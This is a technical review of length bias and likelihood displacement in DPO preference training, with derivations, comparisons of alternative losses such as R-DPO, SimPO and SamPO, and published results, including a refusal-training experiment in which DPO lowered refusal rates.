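$$-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)} \times \pi_\theta(y_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w).$$

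The probability cancels for both the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficients on their log-probability gradients are $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, respectively, equal in size and opposite in sign at any length. We therefore can't conclude anything about length from the ratio of derivatives alone.

The ratio can be very misleading. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the derivative for a 300-token chosen response is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, times as large as the one for a 100-token rejected response. The rejected response still affects training, because the same change in log-probability changes the chosen response's probability by an amount about $10^{60}$ times smaller, which offsets its larger derivative.

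The argument is common in work on DPO. Liu and colleagues take it from *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), which concludes that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a loss that balances such derivatives, and *AdaDPO* (2026) also aims to correct the imbalance. *AdaDPO* gives an example in which the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, and describes the training signal on the rejected response as five times stronger. In the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the chain rule multiplies that signal by one fifth relative to the chosen response's, which cancels the difference.

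*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* goes further and states the inequality for derivatives with respect to log-probabilities, but those derivatives are equal in size. By contrast, *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) writes the gradient in both forms, with the same coefficient for both responses. *3D-Properties* starts from the unequal derivatives, but when it carries them through to the logits, the same factor multiplies the chosen and rejected terms.

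The two responses' log-probabilities can change by different amounts even when their coefficients are equal, because their token gradients can differ in size and direction, and an update for one response can also affect the other. Finding any imbalance requires measuring the parameter gradients or the changes in log-probability.

Liu and colleagues also argue that making a long rejected response less likely doesn't shorten answers. This is doubtful too, because in the simplified calculation it raises the chance of stopping. Their own results suggest that both the chosen and the rejected responses affect length. Their correction shortened answers on AlpacaEval by 41 tokens when applied to only the chosen responses, and by 42 when applied to only the rejected ones.

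As further evidence, Liu and colleagues plot $\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l)$ against the length gap and find a strong relationship. But the plots leave out the reference model, so the relationship mostly reflects the lower probability of longer texts. For example, if every token has probability 0.5, the difference is −139 for a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, even before training, when the DPO margin is zero.

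Leaving out the reference model can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the same low log-probabilities of long responses but argues that the loss can be biased towards *shorter* ones. Both arguments fail because the loss compares each response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model.

### Higher loss on pairs with longer chosen responses

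Shao and colleagues measured the DPO loss during training for 1,000 random pairs and plotted it against the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. The loss was high when the chosen response was longer and low when it was shorter. They conclude that DPO prioritizes pairs with longer chosen responses, which can easily make a model wordy.

The step from loss to priority is sound. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, so the weight factor equals $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$, which always rises with the loss. In the example with log-ratios of −0.02, the pair with the longer chosen response has a loss of 0.91 and the other has a loss of 0.51, which matches the pattern Shao and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their account requires the opposite pattern, in which longer chosen responses have overestimated rewards and therefore a *lower* loss.

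The measurement doesn't show why the loss was higher. Falling probabilities would explain it, but pairs with longer chosen responses might also be harder to learn for some other reason, such as noisier labels. Comparing pairs of similar difficulty, or plotting the log-ratio per token alongside the loss, would help distinguish these explanations.

The tuned models' answer lengths also complicate the inference. Shao and colleagues trained three models with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ on two versions of the UltraFeedback data. One version kept the original responses. For the other, each model wrote five new responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The table shows the change in average answer length on AlpacaEval relative to the starting model.

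| Starting model | Original responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −5% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | −1% | +11% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | −3% | +11% |

With the original responses, all three models became slightly less wordy. If the loss measurement came from a run of that kind, the extra weight on longer chosen responses was not enough to lengthen the answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the wordiness from the second version to the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher, which would be a bias in the data.

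Results for the same starting model also differ between papers. Liu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues all ran DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback and $\beta = 0.1$. Average length on AlpacaEval rose by 21% in Liu and colleagues' run, from 326 tokens to 393, but barely changed in Lu and colleagues' run, from 421 to 422. The learning rates were nearly the same, but Lu and colleagues trained for three epochs and Liu and colleagues for one, with a smaller batch. The papers may also have prepared the data or sampled the answers differently. Anyone who derives longer answers from the DPO formula alone has to explain why the same loss gave length changes of +21%, 0% and −5%.

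### What to log during training

A gradient argument can rule out a proposed mechanism, as the chain rule does for the ratio of derivatives. It can also show which way one small update on particular pairs will move the model, but not how far that change will carry over to new prompts or how thousands of updates will add up. The optimizer also alters the gradient before applying it. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. This largely cancels any factor common to all pairs, such as the $\beta$ in front of the formula, but preserves differences in weight between pairs.

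The missing information is easy to collect. Rafailov and colleagues' published code already returns the implicit rewards of both responses along with the loss, so a researcher only has to store the rewards with the length of each response.

| Quantity to log | Use |
|---|---|
| Weight factor $\sigma(-m)$ by length gap | Shows whether pairs with longer chosen responses get more weight |
| Average of $\sigma(-m)\,d$, beside half the average of $d$ | Separates the effect of changing weights from the initial push of the labels |
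| Log-ratio per token, separately for chosen and rejected responses | Shows whether probabilities are rising or falling |
| Log-ratio by position in the response | Shows whether the later tokens of long responses affect the margin |
| Probability of the end token at fixed points in held-out answers | Shows whether the updates are changing when the model stops |
| Length of newly sampled answers | Measures the quirk itself |

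Logging should start at the first step, because Park and colleagues saw answers almost double in length within a tenth of an epoch. If answers grow while the weight factors stay near 0.5 for every length gap, unequal weighting can't be the cause. The cause could instead be a preference for longer answers in the labels, or a shift of probability to text outside the pairs. If the log-ratios turn negative first, and the average of $\sigma(-m)\,d$ then rises above half the average length gap, the loss is adding to any effect the labels have on length.

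For a more direct check, the researcher makes two small updates, each starting from the same saved checkpoint. One uses pairs where the chosen response is longer, and the other uses pairs where it is shorter, with length gaps of the same sizes. The researcher then measures the end token's probability on held-out answers after each update. In the simplified calculation, the two effects would cancel if the weights were equal, and these measurements show whether they cancel in the real model. Repeating the check at several checkpoints shows whether any imbalance appears only after the log-ratios have moved.

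## Change the loss and keep the preference pairs fixed

Training with a different loss on the same preference pairs can test whether the DPO loss lengthens answers in the ways its gradient suggests. Suppose answers grow under DPO but stay near their starting length under another loss, and the model learns the other preferences in the labels equally well under both. Then the DPO loss contributes to the growth, either by causing it or by magnifying a preference for longer answers in the labels.

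### What has to stay the same

Both runs need the same pairs, starting model, number of steps, test prompts and sampling settings, as well as equal tuning effort. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of LD-DPO's extra setting but list only one value for each competing loss, so part of LD-DPO's advantage may come from the extra tuning.

Using the same $\beta$ in both runs doesn't make them comparable, because $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss. Lu and colleagues trained most losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs at $\beta = 0.1$, but SimPO collapsed at those settings and needed one epoch at $\beta = 2.5$. Settings also matter within a single loss. With SamPO, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.01 shortened this model's answers from 424 tokens to 317, and training for three epochs instead of one at $\beta = 0.1$ shortened them from 420 to 375. DPO and SamPO differed by 47 tokens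 on the same model, about the same as the effect of those two extra epochs.

A fairer method is to train models with each loss at several values of $\beta$ and compare their response lengths at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Lamparth and colleagues note that longer responses accumulate more KL divergence, so it helps to report the divergence per token as well as per response.

Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's distance from the reference model and the length of its answers. With a length penalty, their runs at small $\beta$ produced answers as short as those at $\beta = 0.5$, but the models had moved further from the reference and won more comparisons.

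### Four alternatives to DPO

R-DPO is Park and colleagues' loss. They subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the RLHF goal and repeat the derivation of DPO. The reward becomes $\beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$, and $Z(x)$ cancels as before. With $m$ for the DPO margin and $d = |y_w| - |y_l|$ for the length gap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m + \alpha d)\big].$$

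At the first step, $m$ is zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a length gap of 100 tokens, the weight factor is 0.27 when the chosen response is the longer one and 0.73 when it is the shorter one. R-DPO therefore pushes towards shorter answers even when the labels favour neither length.

SamPO takes $n = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$ tokens at random from each response. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sampled positions, its margin is

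$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\ell_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\ell_\theta(y_{l,t}).$$

If every token has a log-ratio of 0.02, responses of 300 and 100 tokens now both total 2, and the margin is zero.

LD-DPO keeps all the tokens but gives less weight to those beyond the shorter response's length $n$. It replaces a response's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t\le n}\log\pi(y_t) + \lambda\sum_{t>n}\log\pi(y_t), \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

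Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the excess tokens.

SimPO, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, $q_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/|y|$. It also asks for the chosen response to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[q_\theta(y_w) - q_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big].$$

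*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that this matches the training reward to the likelihood the model uses to generate text.

None of these losses removes all information about length from training. Even with LD-DPO at $\lambda = 0$, the model still trains on pairs in which the rejected response stops where the chosen one continues. In the simplified stopping calculation from the previous section, the initial push towards longer answers is proportional to $d$ divided by the average answer length for DPO, and to $d$ divided by the length of the longer response for SamPO. With an average of 200 tokens, a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, this gives 1 for DPO and 0.67 for SamPO, so SamPO should still lengthen answers if the labels favour length.

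### Measured lengths

Lu and colleagues' results, in tokens, cover three starting models:

| Loss | Pythia 2.8B on HH | Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR | Tülu 2 13B on UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | Not reported | Not reported | 262 | 421 |
| DPO | 250 | 54 | 372 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 246 | 47 | 250 | 377 |
| SamPO | 113 | 70 | 339 | 375 |
| SimPO | 15 | 32 | 336 | 375 |

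The HH column is weaker evidence against DPO than it looks. The Pythia models' answers were capped at 256 tokens, so most of the DPO model's answers probably hit the limit, and we don't know how long they would have been without it. The R-DPO figure matches another loss's figure in the same table to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. It also conflicts with Park and colleagues' finding that R-DPO kept Pythia's answers close to their starting length.

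SimPO's 15 tokens are too few for many HH prompts. In one case, the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links" and the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time.

On TL;DR, SamPO's answers were 29% longer than DPO's. This fits the earlier estimate that unequal lengths could matter on HH, where lengths vary widely, but probably not on TL;DR. But $\beta$ also differed between the two datasets.

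On Tülu 2, DPO added 110 tokens and SamPO added 77. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two responses, which added only 21 tokens. Both changes correct for unequal token counts, but SamPO removed 30% of the growth and the averaging method removed 81%, so these runs don't give a single figure for how much of the growth comes from summing over tokens.

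Liu and colleagues compared the losses on six starting models, all trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows average tokens on AlpacaEval:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
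| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

The "base" models had already had supervised fine-tuning on conversations before these runs. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that LD-DPO shortens answers by 10 to 40% relative to DPO, and the lengths in the table give 8 to 39%. In all six cases, LD-DPO's answers were also shorter than the starting model's, even though the chosen responses in UltraFeedback are longer on average. SamPO kept between 41% and 91% of the growth in length under DPO.

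The choice of test prompts can reverse the result. DPO lengthened Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval from 373 tokens to 437, but shortened its answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, from 359 to 321.

### The starting model

Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO for three epochs, using the same pairs and the same $\beta$. Tülu 2's answers grew by 42%, while Llama's stayed at 421 to 422 tokens. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the extensive preference tuning that Llama had already had. The starting model is a likely reason, although Llama's learning rate was also less than half of Tülu 2's. The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because the same Llama model's answers grew by 21% under DPO in Liu and colleagues' runs.

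R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO all brought Llama's answers down to 375 to 377 tokens in Lu and colleagues' runs. DPO barely lengthened the answers, so the other three losses made them shorter than they were before tuning.

Huang and colleagues measured lengths on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, for two versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
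| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,254 | 921 | 731 | 796 |
| Instruct | 580 | 533 | 524 | 505 |

DPO shortened both models' answers. The Instruct model trained on the pairs described earlier, in which the chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. We might expect an 8% drop in length if DPO follows the labels, and this drop counts against the idea that DPO lengthens answers regardless of the data.

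The other model's 27% drop is harder to interpret, because its chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. Its starting average of 1,254 tokens is also about five times the length of the training responses. Some answers may have run on to the 2,048-token limit until DPO taught the model to stop. Reporting the median length and the share of answers that hit the limit would help show whether this happened.

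Across twelve losses, average output length ranged from 516 to 1,588 tokens when starting from the fine-tuned model, but only from 505 to 631 when starting from the Instruct model. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter much more for some starting models than others. Most of the trained models came from the SimPO paper, which tuned the settings for each loss separately, so this is a comparison of whole training recipes rather than of losses alone.

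### Why a loss that shortens answers doesn't identify the cause

A length penalty shortens answers whether the extra length came from the data or the loss. R-DPO's optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. If raters give an extra reward of $c$ per token, setting $\alpha = c$ cancels it exactly. Answers would return to the length they would have without that reward, and an experimenter might blame the DPO loss for a preference that came entirely from the raters.

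On HH, $c$ is about 0.0007 per token by the earlier approximation, which divides the 3.9-token gap by the variance in length. Park and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$, about 14 times as much. With a penalty that large, the optimal policy should write much shorter answers than the starting model, but their penalized models still wrote slightly longer ones. Either training stopped far from the optimum, or something besides the average preference in the labels was lengthening the answers.

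Ferrara and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 human annotators, using three seeds for each loss. Their own loss, BA-DPO, adds a term to the margin to account for the annotators' shared preference for longer responses, so the policy has less of that preference to learn.

| Loss | Tokens, 0.5B | KL per token, 0.5B | Accuracy gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | KL per token, 8B | Accuracy gap, 8B |
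|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 289 | – | – | 310 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.033 | +0.126 | 378 | 0.018 | +0.095 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 0.035 | −0.040 | 317 | 0.020 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.044 | +0.088 | 383 | 0.022 | +0.061 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.033 | +0.019 | 344 | 0.018 | +0.034 |

The accuracy gap measures how much better the implicit reward predicts held-out labels when one response is much longer than the other. A positive gap suggests the policy has learned the annotators' length preference. R-DPO's negative gap suggests it has overcorrected and favours shorter responses.

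BA-DPO removed about half of DPO's lengthening at the same distance from the reference model. SamPO, which equalizes the token counts, removed none. So on this dataset, the extra length more likely comes from the labels than from the unequal sums. But SamPO also moved further from the reference, by a third in the smaller model, and a run at matched distance might have given shorter answers.

Another result from MultiPref is harder to explain by the labels alone. The annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. Yet DPO added 96 tokens to the small model's answers and raised its Markdown rate only from 58% to 62%, a 4-point rise that is within the variation between seeds. The loss may treat length differently from other features, or Markdown may have won so often because formatted responses tend to be longer or better.

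Training with both losses on neutral labels would separate these explanations. If DPO's sum over tokens causes the growth in length, DPO should lengthen answers on these labels, and a loss that only corrects the sum should leave their length unchanged. A length penalty should make answers shorter than they were before training. Lu and colleagues' experiment with one-sided subsets is the closest published test, but it lacks the answer lengths.

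Changing the loss can also fail to shorten answers much. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested R-DPO in iterative training, where the model generates new responses for each round of labelling, and found only a limited reduction in length, possibly because each round of labels reintroduces the preference for length.

### How averaging creates a bias of its own

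*SimPO* has some of the clearest evidence that summing over tokens can cause a length bias. Removing the average over tokens from its loss made the trained model's likelihoods strongly correlated with length, and the model learned poorly from pairs in which the shorter response was chosen.

This evidence doesn't carry over to DPO, because SimPO has no reference model. In the earlier example, one response has 300 tokens, the other has 100, and every token has a probability of 0.5. Without averaging over tokens, and with $\beta = 0.1$, SimPO's margin starts near −14 if the longer response is chosen and near +14 if the shorter one is. Pairs with longer chosen responses then get almost all the weight, whereas in DPO every margin starts at zero.

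Averaging introduces a different problem. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) measured Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average log-probability per token rises with length. They argue that a model can therefore lower a rejected response's score by ending it early instead of learning what is wrong with it.

The responses in the training data are fixed, so the model can't shorten them, but it can become more likely to stop partway through, which lowers the probability of everything that follows in a long rejected response. The weights the loss gives to preference pairs can also push towards shorter answers. Suppose a 300-token response averages −0.8 per token and a 100-token one averages −1.0. With $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, the weight factor is 0.38 if the longer response is chosen and 0.62 if the shorter one is. In the simplified stopping calculation,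 neutral labels would then push towards shorter answers from the first step.

Gupta and colleagues counter the shortcut by penalizing the probability of the end token. The penalty grows with the gap in length between a response and the longest one for the same prompt. Raising the penalty lengthened the model's answers, so it controls length, but this doesn't show that the shortcut had made the answers short. A more direct test would be to measure the end token's probability inside rejected responses before and after training. The 15-token answers on HH fit the shortcut, but SimPO lengthened Tülu 2's answers from 262 tokens to 336, so averaging doesn't always shorten a model's answers.

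### Matching the loss to the labeller

The right correction depends on how the labeller weighs length. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, considers AI labellers whose reward is proportional to length, $r_{\text{LM}}(x,y) = |y|\,r^*(x,y)$, and aims to train a model on $r^*$, the reward per token. Setting $r^*$ equal to the average log-probability, $\log\pi(y \mid x)/|y|$, and comparing it between the two responses gives a loss like SimPO's.

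This argument has a gap because the labels still come from $r_{\text{LM}}$. Suppose a 300-token response has a reward of 0.01 per token and a 100-token response has 0.02. Their totals are 3 and 2, so under the Bradley-Terry model the labeller picks the longer one 73% of the time, although $r^*$ favours the shorter. A loss that averages over tokens still trains on those labels and raises the longer response's score. Under Malladi's assumptions, $r_{\text{LM}}$ equals $\log\pi$, so the loss that sums over tokens is the one that fits the labels. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy, says it works backwards from length normalization, and warns against treating it as a general rule for designing losses.

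R-DPO instead suits a labeller who adds a fixed bonus for each token. The length coefficient in a regression of the labels on length and quality estimates that bonus and so suggests a value for $\alpha$. If the bonus levels off after a few hundred tokens, or applies only to requests for explanations, a single $\alpha$ will correct some pairs too much and others too little.

A correction can also remove something the labeller was right to value. When Huang and colleagues added length normalization to their own loss, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 60.8% to 62.0%, but its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. They suggest that the normalized loss maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total reward. Malladi advises more caution in correcting human labels than AI labels, because people who prefer a longer answer may want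 the extra information.

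## Check whether preferred answers lose probability under correct labels

Length is hard to trace partly because raters often do prefer longer answers. DPO also has a quirk that no rater asks for. It often makes the chosen responses less likely, even when every label is correct. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

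When chosen responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. This does little harm if the probability goes to paraphrases of the chosen response, but it can also go to much worse answers. *DPO-Shift* found the decline on test data as well as training data, so it isn't limited to memorised pairs.

### Why the loss allows it

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while both log-ratios fall, if the rejected response's log-ratio falls further. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response's log-ratio falls from 0 to −5 while the rejected response's falls from 0 to −25, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the log-ratios had moved to +10 and −10, but here the chosen response becomes about 150 times less likely than before training.

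A short calculation shows when this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

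The chosen response loses probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. If $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.5$, the chosen response changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5, so the margin between them still grows.

### One-token answers

Earlier explanations blamed multi-token responses, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. Some of the results were:

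| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These are the largest falls between any two steps of a run, not differences between the start and the end. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 almost all the probability had moved to versions of "no" with a leading space. In Llama, "Sure" finished 0.86 above its starting probability on average, so its fall was temporary and doesn't meet the definition of displacement. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can briefly favour an answer with the opposite meaning, but weaker evidence that this preference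 lasts until the end of training.

The starting model also matters. When Razin and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, only Gemma still moved probability to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector with a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors have in common.

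For example, suppose the model represents "No" as (1, 0), "Never" as (1.2, 1) and "Yes" as (−1, −0.5). Training moves the hidden state along (−0.2, −1), which changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −1.24 and "Yes" by +0.7. "No" gains relative to "Never", but "Yes" gains the most. Razin and colleagues also prove that the chosen token can't lose probability in this setting if the hidden state stays fixed, so the drop in probability depends partly on how the model represents the answers.

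### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with full-length responses, where it matters for safety. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already tuned as assistants, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request. They always labeled refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

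No pair trained the models to prefer complying over refusing. But in more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

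$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which has the same form as the condition on the gradients. They tested it by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the chosen responses fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained probability. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

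Using the score to filter out high-scoring pairs would leave data that favour longer responses, because high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response and low-scoring pairs a longer chosen one. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered the refusal data with a length-corrected version of the score, and kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores.

They compared this with adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen response, and with "gold" pairs that each set a refusal against a non-refusal, both written by other models. The table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability:

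| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term, original pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

In this experiment, both filtering and the extra loss term prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. The chosen responses still lost a lot of probability after filtering, but this displacement no longer reduced refusals, presumably because the probability went to other refusals. A researcher would have had to track both refusals and log-probabilities to see that the filter worked and that the displacement remained.

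The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, so a random subset of the same size would be a useful control. Still, the large changes in log-probability show that the filtered run changed the models.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on how likely the rejected response was initially. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely token, most of the displaced probability goes to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

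It follows from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores (logits) into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent reduces that token's logit, and also raises every token's logit in proportion to its current probability. Take four tokens and a deliberately large step of size 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
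| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10, nearly all of it from B and C. Pushing down A raises the probability of the other tokens. If the chosen response consists of tokens like B and C, an update that targets D also lowers its probability.

Where both responses have the same preceding text, the upward push on the chosen token exactly cancels this side effect. Squeezing therefore happens only after the responses diverge, so it can't explain the one-token results, which come from movement of the hidden state.

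Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, using 5,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and other text. In the run they describe in most detail, all of these became less likely during DPO. Only the sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response became more likely, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The model wouldn't write that sequence as an answer, because each token is predicted from the chosen response's text instead of the model's own. But the rise shows that predictions became more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why some tuned models repeat phrases.

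Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, without changing the preference pairs or the DPO loss. The rejected responses were then no longer unlikely when DPO began, so other responses lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to a normally trained model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time.

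Displacement can also occur when the rejected responses are likely. In the refusal experiment, the models had written both responses themselves, and the probability of the chosen ones still fell.

### Losses that protect the chosen response

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that a model can drive the DPO loss towards zero just by making the rejected response ever less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. Their Bounded-DPO limits how much this can help. It replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

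$$m_{\text{BDPO}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the fraction in the last term can't go below one half, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most $0.69\beta$ to the margin. For a single pair, the chosen response therefore keeps at least half of its original probability as long as the loss stays at or below its starting value.

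Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. On the same pairs, the chosen responses lost probability under DPO and gained it under Bounded-DPO. In a separate experiment with more typical training, Bounded-DPO raised the IFEval score from 25.25 to 27.15 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.73 to 74.28 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from one run, so the benchmark gains could be partly noise.

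*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to attribute the drop to the loss. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective that penalizes changes only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the best policy for this objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its original probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect raises $\beta$ for a response as it becomes less likely, and it reduced displacement when Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on TL;DR.

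*AdaDPO* is sometimes relevant here, but it aims to correct an imbalance that it treats as distinct from displacement. It gives the chosen response's gradient up to twice the weight of the rejected one's. In the earlier gradient example, doubling that weight would turn the chosen response's change from −0.5 into +0.5. But the paper leaves any effect on displacement to future work, so its best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, 48.3% against 46.4% for DPO, doesn't show that displacement fell.

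Changing the loss does not always work. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO, which replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared loss but still depends only on the difference between the two responses. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that several published fixes became unstable with about 100,000 training examples and multiple epochs. Preventing a decline in the chosen response's probability may not prevent other damage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a fine-tuning term largely stopped that decline, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside the training target.

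### Disputes about the cause

The decline isn't inevitable, since the average log-ratio of chosen responses rose on Razin and colleagues' gold pairs and on their least similar UltraFeedback pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that the decline must happen, because the log-ratio averaged over the reference model's own responses equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. But chosen responses are a selected group, and their average can rise while the overall average falls.

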